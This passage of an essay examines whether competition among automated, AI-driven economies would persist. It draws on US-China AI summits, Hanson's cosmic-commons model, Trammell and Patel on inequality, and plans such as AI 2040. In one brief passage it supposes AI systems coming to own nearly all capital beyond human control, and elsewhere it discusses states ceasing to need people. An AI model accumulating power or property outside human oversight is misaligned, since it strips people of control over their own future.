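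The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side has explained how this would work. The two men also discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". They still disagreed about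 wider rules, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

These measures could make an accidental war less likely, especially if they kept machines on both sides from escalating a border clash faster than people could stop it. But they fall far short of a division of resources. Neither government has announced shares of any resource, limits on factories or AI, inspections, or penalties for breaking an agreement. The incident channel helps with misunderstandings but doesn't address the fear that a rival will break its word once it is stronger.

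The American government is also trying to improve its odds of winning. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead and that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. A government that believes this could easily put its chance of winning above 85 per cent, where an even split stops being attractive in the 99-to-1 example.

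Berkowitz says some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting strategic arms in 1972, after two and a half years of formal talks. If American and Chinese negotiators also took nine years to get from a hotline to a treaty, and output doubled every year, the economy would be about five hundred times larger when they signed. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and they still have tariffs to settle.

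## The case that competition would persist

During those nine years of talks, neither country could safely stop building factories. People who expect competition to last think this would stay true until the resources for building ran out, because a country that stopped would soon have far fewer factories than one that continued.

### The price of slowing down

Today's great powers consume most of what they produce despite competing with each other, in part because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Full automation would remove that reason not to build more, so rivalry could still push the owners of automated factories to reinvest as much as Binder expects.

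*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* illustrates the cost of restraint with two countries of equal size. Each would grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if it reinvested everything, which means doubling about every ten months. One does this while the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces twice as much. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, a country that starts with an output of 1 and reinvests a fraction *s* produces, after *t* years,

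*Y*(*t*) = e^(0.8*st*)

Even a country determined to win would have to consume some of its output, so suppose A reinvests 90 per cent and B reinvests 50 per cent.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total | A's consumption | B's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 65% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 37 | 7.4 | 83% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,339 | 55 | 96% | 134 | 27 |

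After ten years, B's people consume over fifty times as much as they did at the start, but by then A has 96 per cent of the total. B's restraint lets its people live better than A's for only the first few years. From the fifth year on, A's people live better.

A rival that matched A's effort would make it hard for A to relax. If A took a single year off to enjoy its wealth, its share of their combined output would fall from half to about a third, whether it took off the first year or the tenth.

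The pressure to reinvest would be weakest at the beginning. In the model of the changeover in *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, a country that reinvests half its output first doubles its energy output in 4.3 years, assuming factories run around the clock and new capacity takes half a year to build. Reinvesting 70 per cent or more shortens this only to 4.1 years, because the industries that make machines and metals can't expand any faster. A government could therefore let its people share the early gains and delay the first doubling by only a couple of months. Once those industries have caught up, reinvesting less would slow growth more.

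The 90 per cent reinvestment rate is not a forecast either. Part 2 notes that people would reinvest a smaller share if attractive new consumer goods appeared, or if they feared that a catastrophe might cut the future short. Voters would normally object to consuming only a tenth of what they produce. But Binder points out that rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and that full automation could end every government's need for taxpayers and soldiers.

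A's lead would also be temporary if each country could grow only to a fixed size. Suppose each has enough land and energy to grow a hundredfold and neither can take the other's. A reaches its limit after 6.4 years, when it is nearly eight times as large as B. B keeps growing and catches up about five years later. Reinvesting more gives A a permanent advantage only if A defeats B or claims resources that neither owned while it is ahead.

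Leads can fade for other reasons. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of simulations with very different assumptions, some leads shrank because technology spread or because the leader could not add capital quickly. Others grew until the follower could no longer compete, and reinvestment alone could cause this, even without rapidly self-improving AI. A follower that acted while the gap was small did much better than one that waited. The model takes each side's saving rate as given, so it doesn't test Binder's claim that rivals would push each other's rates up.

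If one side's lead keeps growing, that side eventually wins and the competition ends. The race to reinvest continues only if both sides grow at about the same rate, or if the one behind can keep copying the leader.

### When most actors ignore the race

Competition can determine who ends up with most of the world's resources even if hardly anyone is trying to win. Suppose ten countries start out equal. Nine reinvest half their output and ignore the tenth, which reinvests 90 per cent. After seven years the tenth produces as much as the other nine combined, and after 21 years it produces 99 per cent of everything. The nine still want a comfortable world, but their preferences govern a shrinking share of it. Within a country, the same process would shift wealth towards the most patient savers.

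In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

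Modern states don't look like the products of such ruthless selection. Assadi observes that many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these states less competitive. One explanation is that technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate a policy that puts a state at a disadvantage before a new invention changes which policies do so. Self-replicating factories might speed up invention and so help such policies survive. But they would also let the effects of a difference in policy add up within years instead of centuries.

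The difference in reinvestment rates still has to be fairly large. If the tenth country reinvested 55 per cent instead of 90, it would need 55 years to match the output of the other nine, and all ten would have reached the Earth's heat limit decades earlier. Selection for slightly faster growth needs much more room than one planet offers, and the best-known model of it is about interstellar colonization.

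### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks how colonists would behave at the edge of a wave of settlement that had been spreading through space for a very long time. Space in the model is mostly desert, with scattered "oases" such as stars. Settlement proceeds in a cycle:

1. A "seed", a craft carrying whatever it takes to start a self-copying industry, lands at an empty oasis. The first seed to arrive owns the place, because nobody enforces claims to oases that nobody has reached.
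2. The seed grows into a colony, which uses the oasis's resources to expand.
3. When growth there begins to slow, the colony spends what it has built on launching new seeds.
4. Breakdowns and collisions destroy many of the seeds on the way. The survivors land at other oases and begin again.

If every landing succeeds, a colony's number of surviving offspring is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is what it has to spend, *C* is the cost of one seed and *A* is how many seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. With a million units to spend, a cost of ten units per seed and one survivor in a thousand, a colony would found 100 new ones.

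But a colony that can found 100 others can choose to found fewer and move faster. It can leave before it has finished growing, or fly at a speed that destroys more of its seeds. Its few surviving descendants then reach the next empty oases before anyone else's. Some of those descendants also give up successors for speed, and the leading edge speeds up until its colonies have no surplus left to give up. At that point *G* equals 1, meaning that each colony at the edge leaves one successor on average and uses everything else it produces to go faster.

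In "Burning the Cosmic Commons," Hanson calculates how many resources colonists would spend to improve their odds. Suppose the danger is the same for every mile of the journey and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives. If the seeds were twice as tough, one in a million would survive, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed. The title refers to the resources this race consumes, which could have supported other things.

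In a later, less technical account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes the colonists this process would produce. They would have few luxuries, because those who devoted many resources to comfort would have fallen behind the frontier long ago, though they might still find their lives happy and noble. They would also do little conquering, because Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. The colonists would therefore compete for unclaimed resources.

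The result depends on several assumptions:

- Colonists differ in how they expand, and their descendants keep the same habits.
- Colonies are independent, and no government can control the frontier.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has access to it.
- Colonies gain little by developing neighbouring oases together.
- The wave passes through many generations of colonies, which gives selection time to work.

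Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that assumptions like these will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim about a much later period than the first decades of self-replicating factories. Still, the model shows that competition could continue even after every colonist had become extremely productive, because colonists at the edge would use any surplus to get ahead.

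### Expanding first and living well later

A civilisation that cared about more than expansion could copy the tactics of one that cared only about expansion. One reply to Hanson compares two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with rich, happy lives and one that only wants to spread. The first can spread as fast as possible until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then use its resources to make lives good. Its seeds would have to carry an instruction to do this, which would add very little to the information they already need. If the instruction slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years, a far smaller effect than that of ordinary accidents along the way.

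The plan works because the race eventually ends. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, and Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that even at the speed of light, travellers could never reach anything now more than about 15 billion light years away. As colonists run out of places to claim, they have less reason to use up an oasis's resources to travel faster.

This is a good answer to the fear that competition would leave nothing worth having. But it doesn't show that competition would be short, because the patient civilisation has to race for billions of years before it can stop. Its goals also have to survive repeated copying. Machines can manage this better than animals because they can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors. Assadi similarly suggests that AI systems might keep a civilisation's values fixed, since they need not age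 and their makers could restore them to an earlier state.

Hanson also allows that some colonists could live well behind the frontier. A colony can leave a few members at an oasis without slowing much, so selection works only weakly against this, and those who stay could turn an abandoned region into a busy one. But their values are hard to predict, because the race wouldn't have selected for them.

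On Earth, the security dilemma would make it harder to postpone enjoyment. A country might plan to reinvest 90 per cent of its output for ten years and then live splendidly, but its rivals can't be sure that it will stop reinvesting.

### Fewer generations

Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short hops from oasis to oasis with an earlier model he developed with Stuart Armstrong. In that model, a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes then settle the stars in each galaxy. This takes only a few generations, so selection has little chance to change the goals the founders set.

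The founders might still race one another, however. Sandberg considers a group that makes probes out of a fraction *f* of its available mass and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes leave at a speed of

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. If the group turns half its mass into energy, the probes travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it turns nine-tenths into energy, they travel at 99.5 per cent. Over a billion light years, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster probes would arrive about 150 million years earlier. A group that cared only about arriving first would burn most of what it had, even if it launched just once.

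When two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster, so it gets every target it aims for. The poorer group's best hope is to launch secretly or concentrate on a few destinations. Settling space in a few generations would protect the founders' values from selection, but it would make how resources are divided among them at launch extremely important. Sandberg also cautions that the earlier model was not designed for speed and that internal competition might lead to different strategies.

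### A frontier that moves outward

Some writers on space policy expect rivals to compete first for the Earth, then for the solar system and then for the galaxy. If no one dominated the Earth, rivals would compete for the Sun's energy, and a country that did badly in one contest might recover in the next.

Suppose the heat limit has stopped growth on Earth, where A has 90 per cent of output and B has 10 per cent. B puts 1 per cent of its output into a self-copying industry in space that doubles every year. After about ten years, that industry produces as much as A does on Earth, so B's earlier weakness hardly matters.

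This works only if A does not respond. If A sent the same fraction of its output into space on the same day, its industry there would stay nine times as large as B's. A could also threaten B's launch sites. Critics of the three-stage account add that anyone with machines able to multiply in space could have multiplied them on Earth first, so one side might have won before the contest left the planet. Even a proponent of the account guesses that there is about a 70 per cent chance that events on Earth will settle who controls the long-term future, with nearly all the remaining probability assigned to the solar system and very little to the race to other stars.

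Rivals would probably compete for the stars last. In Hanson's model, selection favours colonists who don't set out until growth at home is slowing. Sandberg finds that on a journey of a billion light years, probes that leave a year later still arrive at least as early if the delay raises their speed by a billionth of the speed of light. Rivals whose industries were still doubling every year around the Sun would therefore have good reason to stay and build. A new frontier prolongs competition mainly when at least two independent powers survive the previous contest and can reach it.

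### An authority over the frontier

A strong and lasting central government could end selection by stopping anyone from expanding faster than it allowed. Hanson accepts this, but thinks the government would have to exist before the first independent colonists got away. While industry near the Earth is still growing, the government can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows and technology stops improving, it is unlikely to catch colonists who already have a long lead. Among the planets, messages take hours at most, so enforcement depends on power and political will rather than on the speed of light.

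Enforceable property rights would require less than a limit on growth would. If rivals had fixed shares of the unclaimed resources, the slower one would reach its full size later, like B in the hundredfold example. Inspectors would need to know who had built where, but not how much each country reinvested. But B would have to trust A to respect those shares during the years when A was nearly eight times its size.

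Assadi lists three things that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or defences so good that nobody has to keep up with rivals. If nothing else can stop it, the chance that competition decides the future is the chance that none of the three arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government has a 30 per cent chance of forming, coordination has a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't, and strong defence has a 40 per cent chance if both fail. The chance that none arrives is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Dismissing the possibility of endless competition therefore requires being very confident about at least one of the three.

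### When to expect it to last

Competition among rich, automated powers would probably continue if all of the following were true. Each can be checked, at least roughly.

- **At least two powers can grow without each other's help.** The test is whether each could keep doubling its output for several years under a complete trade embargo. If only one could, it could stop the others by refusing to sell them parts.
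- **Leads stay small or fade.** If the ratio between the largest powers' outputs holds steady over several doublings, the race can go on. If it keeps widening, someone is about to win. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly each side puts AI to use, how heavily it invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use.
- **Falling behind is costly even for the rich.** This is true if a power with a tenth of its rival's output can't deter an attack, or if valuable resources still go to whoever arrives first. If neither is the case, a contented power can safely stop.
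- **Nobody can enforce a limit or a division.** The evidence against this would be a great power that gave up a site or shut down factories because an inspector or a court told it to, when it was strong enough to refuse.

If these conditions held, national accounts should show a country reinvesting most of its output even after its households lived as well as wealthy Americans, and reinvesting more whenever a rival did. If the country and its rivals let consumption rise instead, the reinvestment race would be ending.

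## What each outcome would mean for how the wealth is shared

If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times what the world produces today. Binder estimates that giving every human the living standard of a wealthy American would take roughly that much. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation, and that the main obstacles would be political.

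The share that owners would have to give up falls as the economy grows.

| Size of the economy compared with today | Share of output that would make everyone rich | Years after reaching ten times today's size, at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 100% | 0 |
| 20-fold | 50% | 1 |
| 100-fold | 10% | 3.3 |
| 200-fold | 5% | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1% | 6.6 |

Waste heat might keep the economy on Earth from growing anywhere near a thousandfold, but even if it grew a hundredfold, the cost would be a tenth of output, a far smaller share than most rich countries now collect in tax. In *Life after work*, Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, argues that machines can't replace most workers without also raising output enormously. That is probably true of total output, but it doesn't tell us who would receive it.

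The table also shows that each year of waiting halves the share of the owner's wealth that giving would take, so even an owner who sincerely means to share has a reason to delay. The people who are waiting need some way to make sure that the owner eventually shares.

### What people lose when nobody needs their work

Binder thinks governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them politically accountable. He writes that full automation, by removing that need, "could make every state a petrostate", like those whose rulers live off oil and ignore their people. He compares workers to horses, which pulled ploughs and carried cavalry until engines replaced them.

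This worry is sometimes called the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that fund their governments with oil or diamonds. A government that relies on taxes from workers gains by keeping them healthy and educated, but if its income comes from machines, it gains more by buying machines than by spending on workers.

Wealth would also buy more than it does now. Rudolf's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance would still be finite, so prices would still determine who got what. It adds that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. A billionaire or a dictator has to find capable people and persuade them to help, and those people can refuse, leave or talk to journalists. An owner who could buy the same work from machines would not have these problems.

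Research on "gradual disempowerment" extends the argument from the economy to the state. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the researcher Jan Kulveit lists what keeps a state under human control: people do its thinking, staff its army and police, vote, and can revolt. He expects the state to depend less on humans in all these ways at about the same time as their labour loses value. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one would have less reason to leave office if no soldier or clerk could refuse its orders.

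Not all oil states fit this picture. Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its own fund. Both had working elections before the oil money arrived, so voters could decide what to do with it. The Gulf monarchies share a great deal with their citizens without competitive elections, but migrant workers, who outnumber citizens in several of them, get much less. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes can still share its wealth, but it may limit who it shares with.

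Another reply, from Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), is that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour earns little, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people also help to enforce this system on one another, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue tax evaders. This is good evidence that people can keep an income for decades without producing anything. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in a fully automated state, because today's pensioners live among workers who vote, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves.

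Trammell and Patel think citizens could keep some power over the state even after their work lost its value. People can have power because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and the ability to destroy may stay widespread. Trammell and Patel say democracy would need deliberate upkeep, just as people now go to the gym for the fitness they used to get from work. Kulveit doubts that a capacity for violence would help. Engineered viruses, the example Trammell and Patel give, are much more dangerous to people than to a state run on machines, and a government that feared its population would have a motive to shrink or confine it.

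Epoch AI also describes a less violent kind of leverage, in which people own some of the capital and hold switches that can shut down part of it, much as workers can strike. Someone would have to install the switches while the owners could still be made to accept them.

### Inequality when machines earn all the income

Trammell and Patel ask how unequal the world would become if democracy survived, the law protected property and nobody redistributed anything. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or spendthrift heirs break up their fortunes.

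Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate capital, each piece earns less and wages rise. They imagine a desert where a small group owns all the oases. Any owner gains by digging another, but if they all keep digging, water eventually becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. In developed countries, capital's share of income has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent for centuries.

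If robots can do every job, this correction stops working. Machines then replace labour instead of needing it, they stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to build robots or chips. Ownership of listed shares is far more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

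Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Some people expect the distribution of wealth to stop changing at that point. Their argument, as Alexander sets it out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and nobody will move up by working or founding a company. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen, because some people save more than others and rich investors can buy into private firms that small savers can't. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

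Fast growth widens the wealth gap between patient and impatient owners. Suppose two families have equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while the other reinvests 80 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the first family will be 5 per cent richer than the second after ten years. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, it will be 72 per cent richer. Today an heir who wastes a fortune can get a job, but in a world of self-replicating factories neither the heir nor the heir's children could earn the money back.

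The patient owners might include charities. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but at a 100 per cent annual return, one that spent only the minimum would still nearly double in size every year. Whether that helped poor people would depend on when the foundation spent the money, and on what.

### The end of catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have had plenty of underused labour, and imported machines and methods could quickly make it more productive. Full automation would remove this advantage. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

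Natural resources would help some poor countries, but not enough. As long as resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, poor countries would get no more than that share from them, even if they owned every mine and oil well on Earth. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

*The Global Justice Platform* (2026), a plan from the World Inequality Lab, which Piketty co-directs, relies heavily on catch-up growth to close the income gap between countries. Average income is now about 280 euros a month in sub-Saharan Africa, against 4,000 to 4,500 in Europe and North America. The plan would bring the average in every country to 5,000 euros by 2100. Incomes in sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow by nearly 4 per cent a year for 75 years, supported by heavy investment in education, health and infrastructure.

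The money would come from global taxes on the income and wealth of about the richest 1 per cent of people, and from a World Sovereign Fund that invests part of the tax revenue. According to the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*, the wealth tax alone would at first raise 8 to 10 per cent of world output a year. If Trammell and Patel are right, automation would mean employers no longer pay for skills, which would undermine the plan's use of schooling to raise incomes. The sovereign fund would then matter more, because it could own the robots.

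### Two objections to the forecast

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share of income would reach zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment no matter how much of it exists. The second is hard to meet because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent for delaying their spending, capital has to earn more than 33 per cent a year forever.

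On Binder's figures, a fully automated economy could grow by 80 per cent a year after replacing worn-out machines, which would be far above that threshold at first. Growth might fall below it once good sites ran short, but the income would then go to landowners, and people who own neither land nor machines would not benefit.

Still, it matters a great deal whether labour keeps a small share of output or none. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 20. Total wages would be about 33 times today's level, and anyone with a job could be rich without dividends or gifts. For ordinary households, one of the most important uncertainties is therefore whether people keep even a modest set of tasks that machines can't take over.

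In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the other objection, that the forecast assumes humans will go on owning the capital, understand enough to control it, and be able to rely on courts to protect it. If AI systems are allowed to own property and invest better than people do, they could end up with nearly all the capital. *On Owning Galaxies* also doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. Both are objections to the forecast's premises rather than its reasoning, and they suggest that shares would be poor insurance.

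If humans stay in control, Mowshowitz expects the result to depend on which humans they are. A working democracy would probably redistribute a great deal of the wealth. If voters had lost control, any sharing would be charity, because the recipients could no longer demand it. He thinks this would cost little, because a very small tax could make everyone alive richer than they can now imagine.

### Taxing machines that can move

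Trammell and Patel see a progressive worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep wealth from concentrating. Owners can avoid a tax in one country by building their next factory in another. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade, and at 100 per cent, in less than a year. Robots also need no skilled local workforce, so the new factories can go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

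Governments can pressure tax havens now because the havens' economies are small. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. A haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht argues that taxing capital income would lower wages even if every country imposed the tax, because owners who couldn't move their money abroad could still spend it instead of investing it. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax and a government takes half of all capital income, a machine has to earn 10 per cent before anyone will pay for it. Investors then build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages.

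That is a good argument against heavy capital taxes while most people live on wages. It weakens as wages shrink, because the taxes would then mainly slow growth. If a tax lowered reinvestment from 90 to 80 per cent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, the doubling time would rise from under twelve months to thirteen. A world that wanted to make everyone rich could accept that delay, but a country in a close race might think it couldn't.

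Other taxes have their own limits. Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the small share of income that those resources now earn. Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than other capital taxes do, but Mowshowitz expects them to raise little if medicine stops rich people from dying. Trammell and Patel consider a legal minimum on spending, which would keep patient savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Mowshowitz objects that owners would waste vast resources to comply. A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would keep people comfortable without discouraging saving, but ownership would become as concentrated as it would without the tax.

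This last proposal separates two aims that the word "redistribution" covers: giving people goods and giving them some control. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, the Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) separately assess what each of eleven policies would do for people's welfare and for their agency, along with how feasible it is and how well it would last in different scenarios. A monthly payment that a government can cancel might do very well on welfare and badly on agency.

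Several current proposals would give people a stake before automation is complete. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a report on an international survey about AI wealth, mentions OpenAI's idea of a public fund that would give every American an automatic share in AI companies, and congressional candidate Alex Bores's proposal for a dividend as insurance for workers who lose their jobs. Both would be easier to create now than after their beneficiaries had lost their bargaining power. However, they are national schemes, and a fund for Americans would not give people in other countries a share.

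### Four outcomes

How much of this is possible depends on whether competition among the powerful ends, and on how.

| What happens to competition | Ordinary people in leading countries | Poor countries | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends by satiation | Probably comfortable, if owners feel even slight goodwill | Could become rich by running factories of their own | Whether contented owners share technology and sites |
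| One actor wins | Anything from great wealth to nothing | The same range, but without a vote | The winner's aims and any limits set beforehand |
| Rivals settle | Rich if their government shares its portion | Whatever the signatories leave them | Who takes part, and whether the deal lasts |
| It continues | Better off, but less than output would allow | Help for useful allies and little for others | How close the race is, and what rivals need from people |

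**Satiation.** Owners who already had all they wanted would give up almost nothing by sharing. Billionaires now give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and its owners gave 6 per cent of its output to the poor, the poor would receive six times what the whole world produces today.

Owners who have all they want might let output level off at ten or twenty times today's. Making everyone rich from an economy twenty times today's size would take half its output, and owners who were happy to give up 1 per cent might not agree to that.

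They could give away factories instead of goods. Suppose a poor country receives a set of machines that produces 1 per cent as much as its present economy and doubles every year. After ten years, the machines produce ten times as much as the whole country did at the start. The country would need enough land, ore and energy, and a supply of any parts the factories couldn't make. A donor who felt safe would have no military reason to refuse, whereas in a rivalry the same gift could arm an enemy. This could make satiation the best of the four outcomes for poor countries, even if total output ends up lower than in the others.

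**Victory.** A single winner could share its wealth more easily than anyone else because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no tax havens to contend with, but it would also have the least reason to share. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about how governments should handle superintelligence, warns that even if AI companies keep their systems under control, a tiny group or one person could command the world's only army of superintelligences.

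It would help if the winner were a democracy, but *How to make the future better* warns that democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. The winning country's voters would also be a small minority of humanity. If the United States won, about 96 per cent of people would live elsewhere.

Rich countries now spend roughly 0.3 per cent of their income on foreign aid. At that rate, a winner whose economy was a thousand times today's world output would give away three times that output every year, while one whose economy was a hundred times as large would give away less than a third of it. Even this low rate of giving could end severe poverty if growth went far enough, but nothing would oblige the winner to maintain it. Poor countries would do best to get firm promises while the future winner still needed their ore, votes or cooperation.

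**Settlement.** A treaty between the leading powers would help with taxation as well as security. If inspectors knew where all the chips and robot factories were, governments could tax them, and owners would have few ways to evade the tax. But the treaty might leave out most of humanity, or guarantee a dictator a permanent share along with everybody else.

*AI 2040* describes a settlement of this kind in detail in its main plan, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence and delay it until 2040, and all AI research becomes public. The two countries also restrict AI-driven growth to monitored zones so that neither outgrows the other (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Growth is still extremely fast, capped at one doubling a year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change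 the ending*, a summary of an interview about the scenario. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

People live on a "citizen's dividend". Alexander puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. An article on Webull puts it at $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. In that article, companies pay fees for computing and robot permits, and most of the money goes to American adults. In both accounts, by 2035 an American would receive more in a year than most now earn in a decade.

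The rest of the world gets much less from the American scheme. Webull reports payments averaging $1,200 a year to about four billion adults abroad, excluding China, which has its own boom. That would cost almost $5 trillion a year and would matter a great deal to the very poor, but it comes to only $100 a month each. Other countries also get access to the AI systems and data centres on their territory. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" and says it isn't strictly necessary. In the AI Futures Project's model, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, but most people could gain far less than the average.

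So even a plan written to show the best course its creators could think of treats foreigners mainly as recipients. The interview summary puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Countries outside the deal could expect more if, at the time of the talks, they had something the signatories needed, such as a factory in the chip supply chain.

**Continued competition.** If powers are still competing to grow, giving away output that could be reinvested slows the giver's growth. Suppose two equal powers each reinvest 90 per cent of their output and grow as fast as Binder's figures allow. If one diverts 1 per cent of its output from reinvestment to the poor each year, its output after ten years will be 8 per cent smaller than it would have been, and will make up 48 per cent of the two powers' total. If it diverts 10 per cent, its output will be 55 per cent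 smaller and make up 31 per cent of the total.

So rivals could give away 1 per cent and still keep up, but giving away a tenth could lose them the race. At first, 1 per cent would buy very little. After ten years each economy would be more than a thousand times its original size, and the same 1 per cent could make many people rich. But unless both sides agreed to share, each would be tempted to wait another year before giving anything away.

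Competition can also help people who would otherwise have no leverage. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both sent aid to poor countries they wanted on their side. Rivals with self-replicating factories might pay well for launch sites, ore or a vote in an international body. They would have less interest in a country that had none of these, and they might invade a country with very good ore and weak defences instead of paying it.

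### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

*AI 2040* leaves the question of how to divide up space to an epilogue. Alexander says this was out of concern that Washington policymakers would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim on resources in space and may sell it, so people who were already wealthy could buy up other people's shares. Those who sold would still be rich by the standards of 2026, but people disagree about whether that would be good enough.

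Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death for himself or the people he loves, even if others owned galaxies. But according to him, Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone had an income of $10 million a year.

Critics of the epilogue say that comparisons with mansions are misleading, because owners could use extra galaxies, like the second half of a planet, to live longer. They also worry that, in the years before the division, people who believe their wealth on the day AI takes over will permanently fix their family's rank have a strong incentive to grab what they can and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains.

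One proposed remedy would forbid people to sell or borrow against their share of space, as American law does with most pension rights. Another would divide only the nearest resources now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. Both would make it harder for fortunes made in one period to become permanent, but the second would reward people who had many descendants before the next allocation.

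The sales might not happen on the scale critics fear. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader calculated that each person would receive about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which is roughly two galaxies, and doubted that Earth had enough money to buy out more than a small minority of people. But people who are poor when they receive a claim may not wait for a good price, especially if the asset is billions of light years away and the buyer offers cash.

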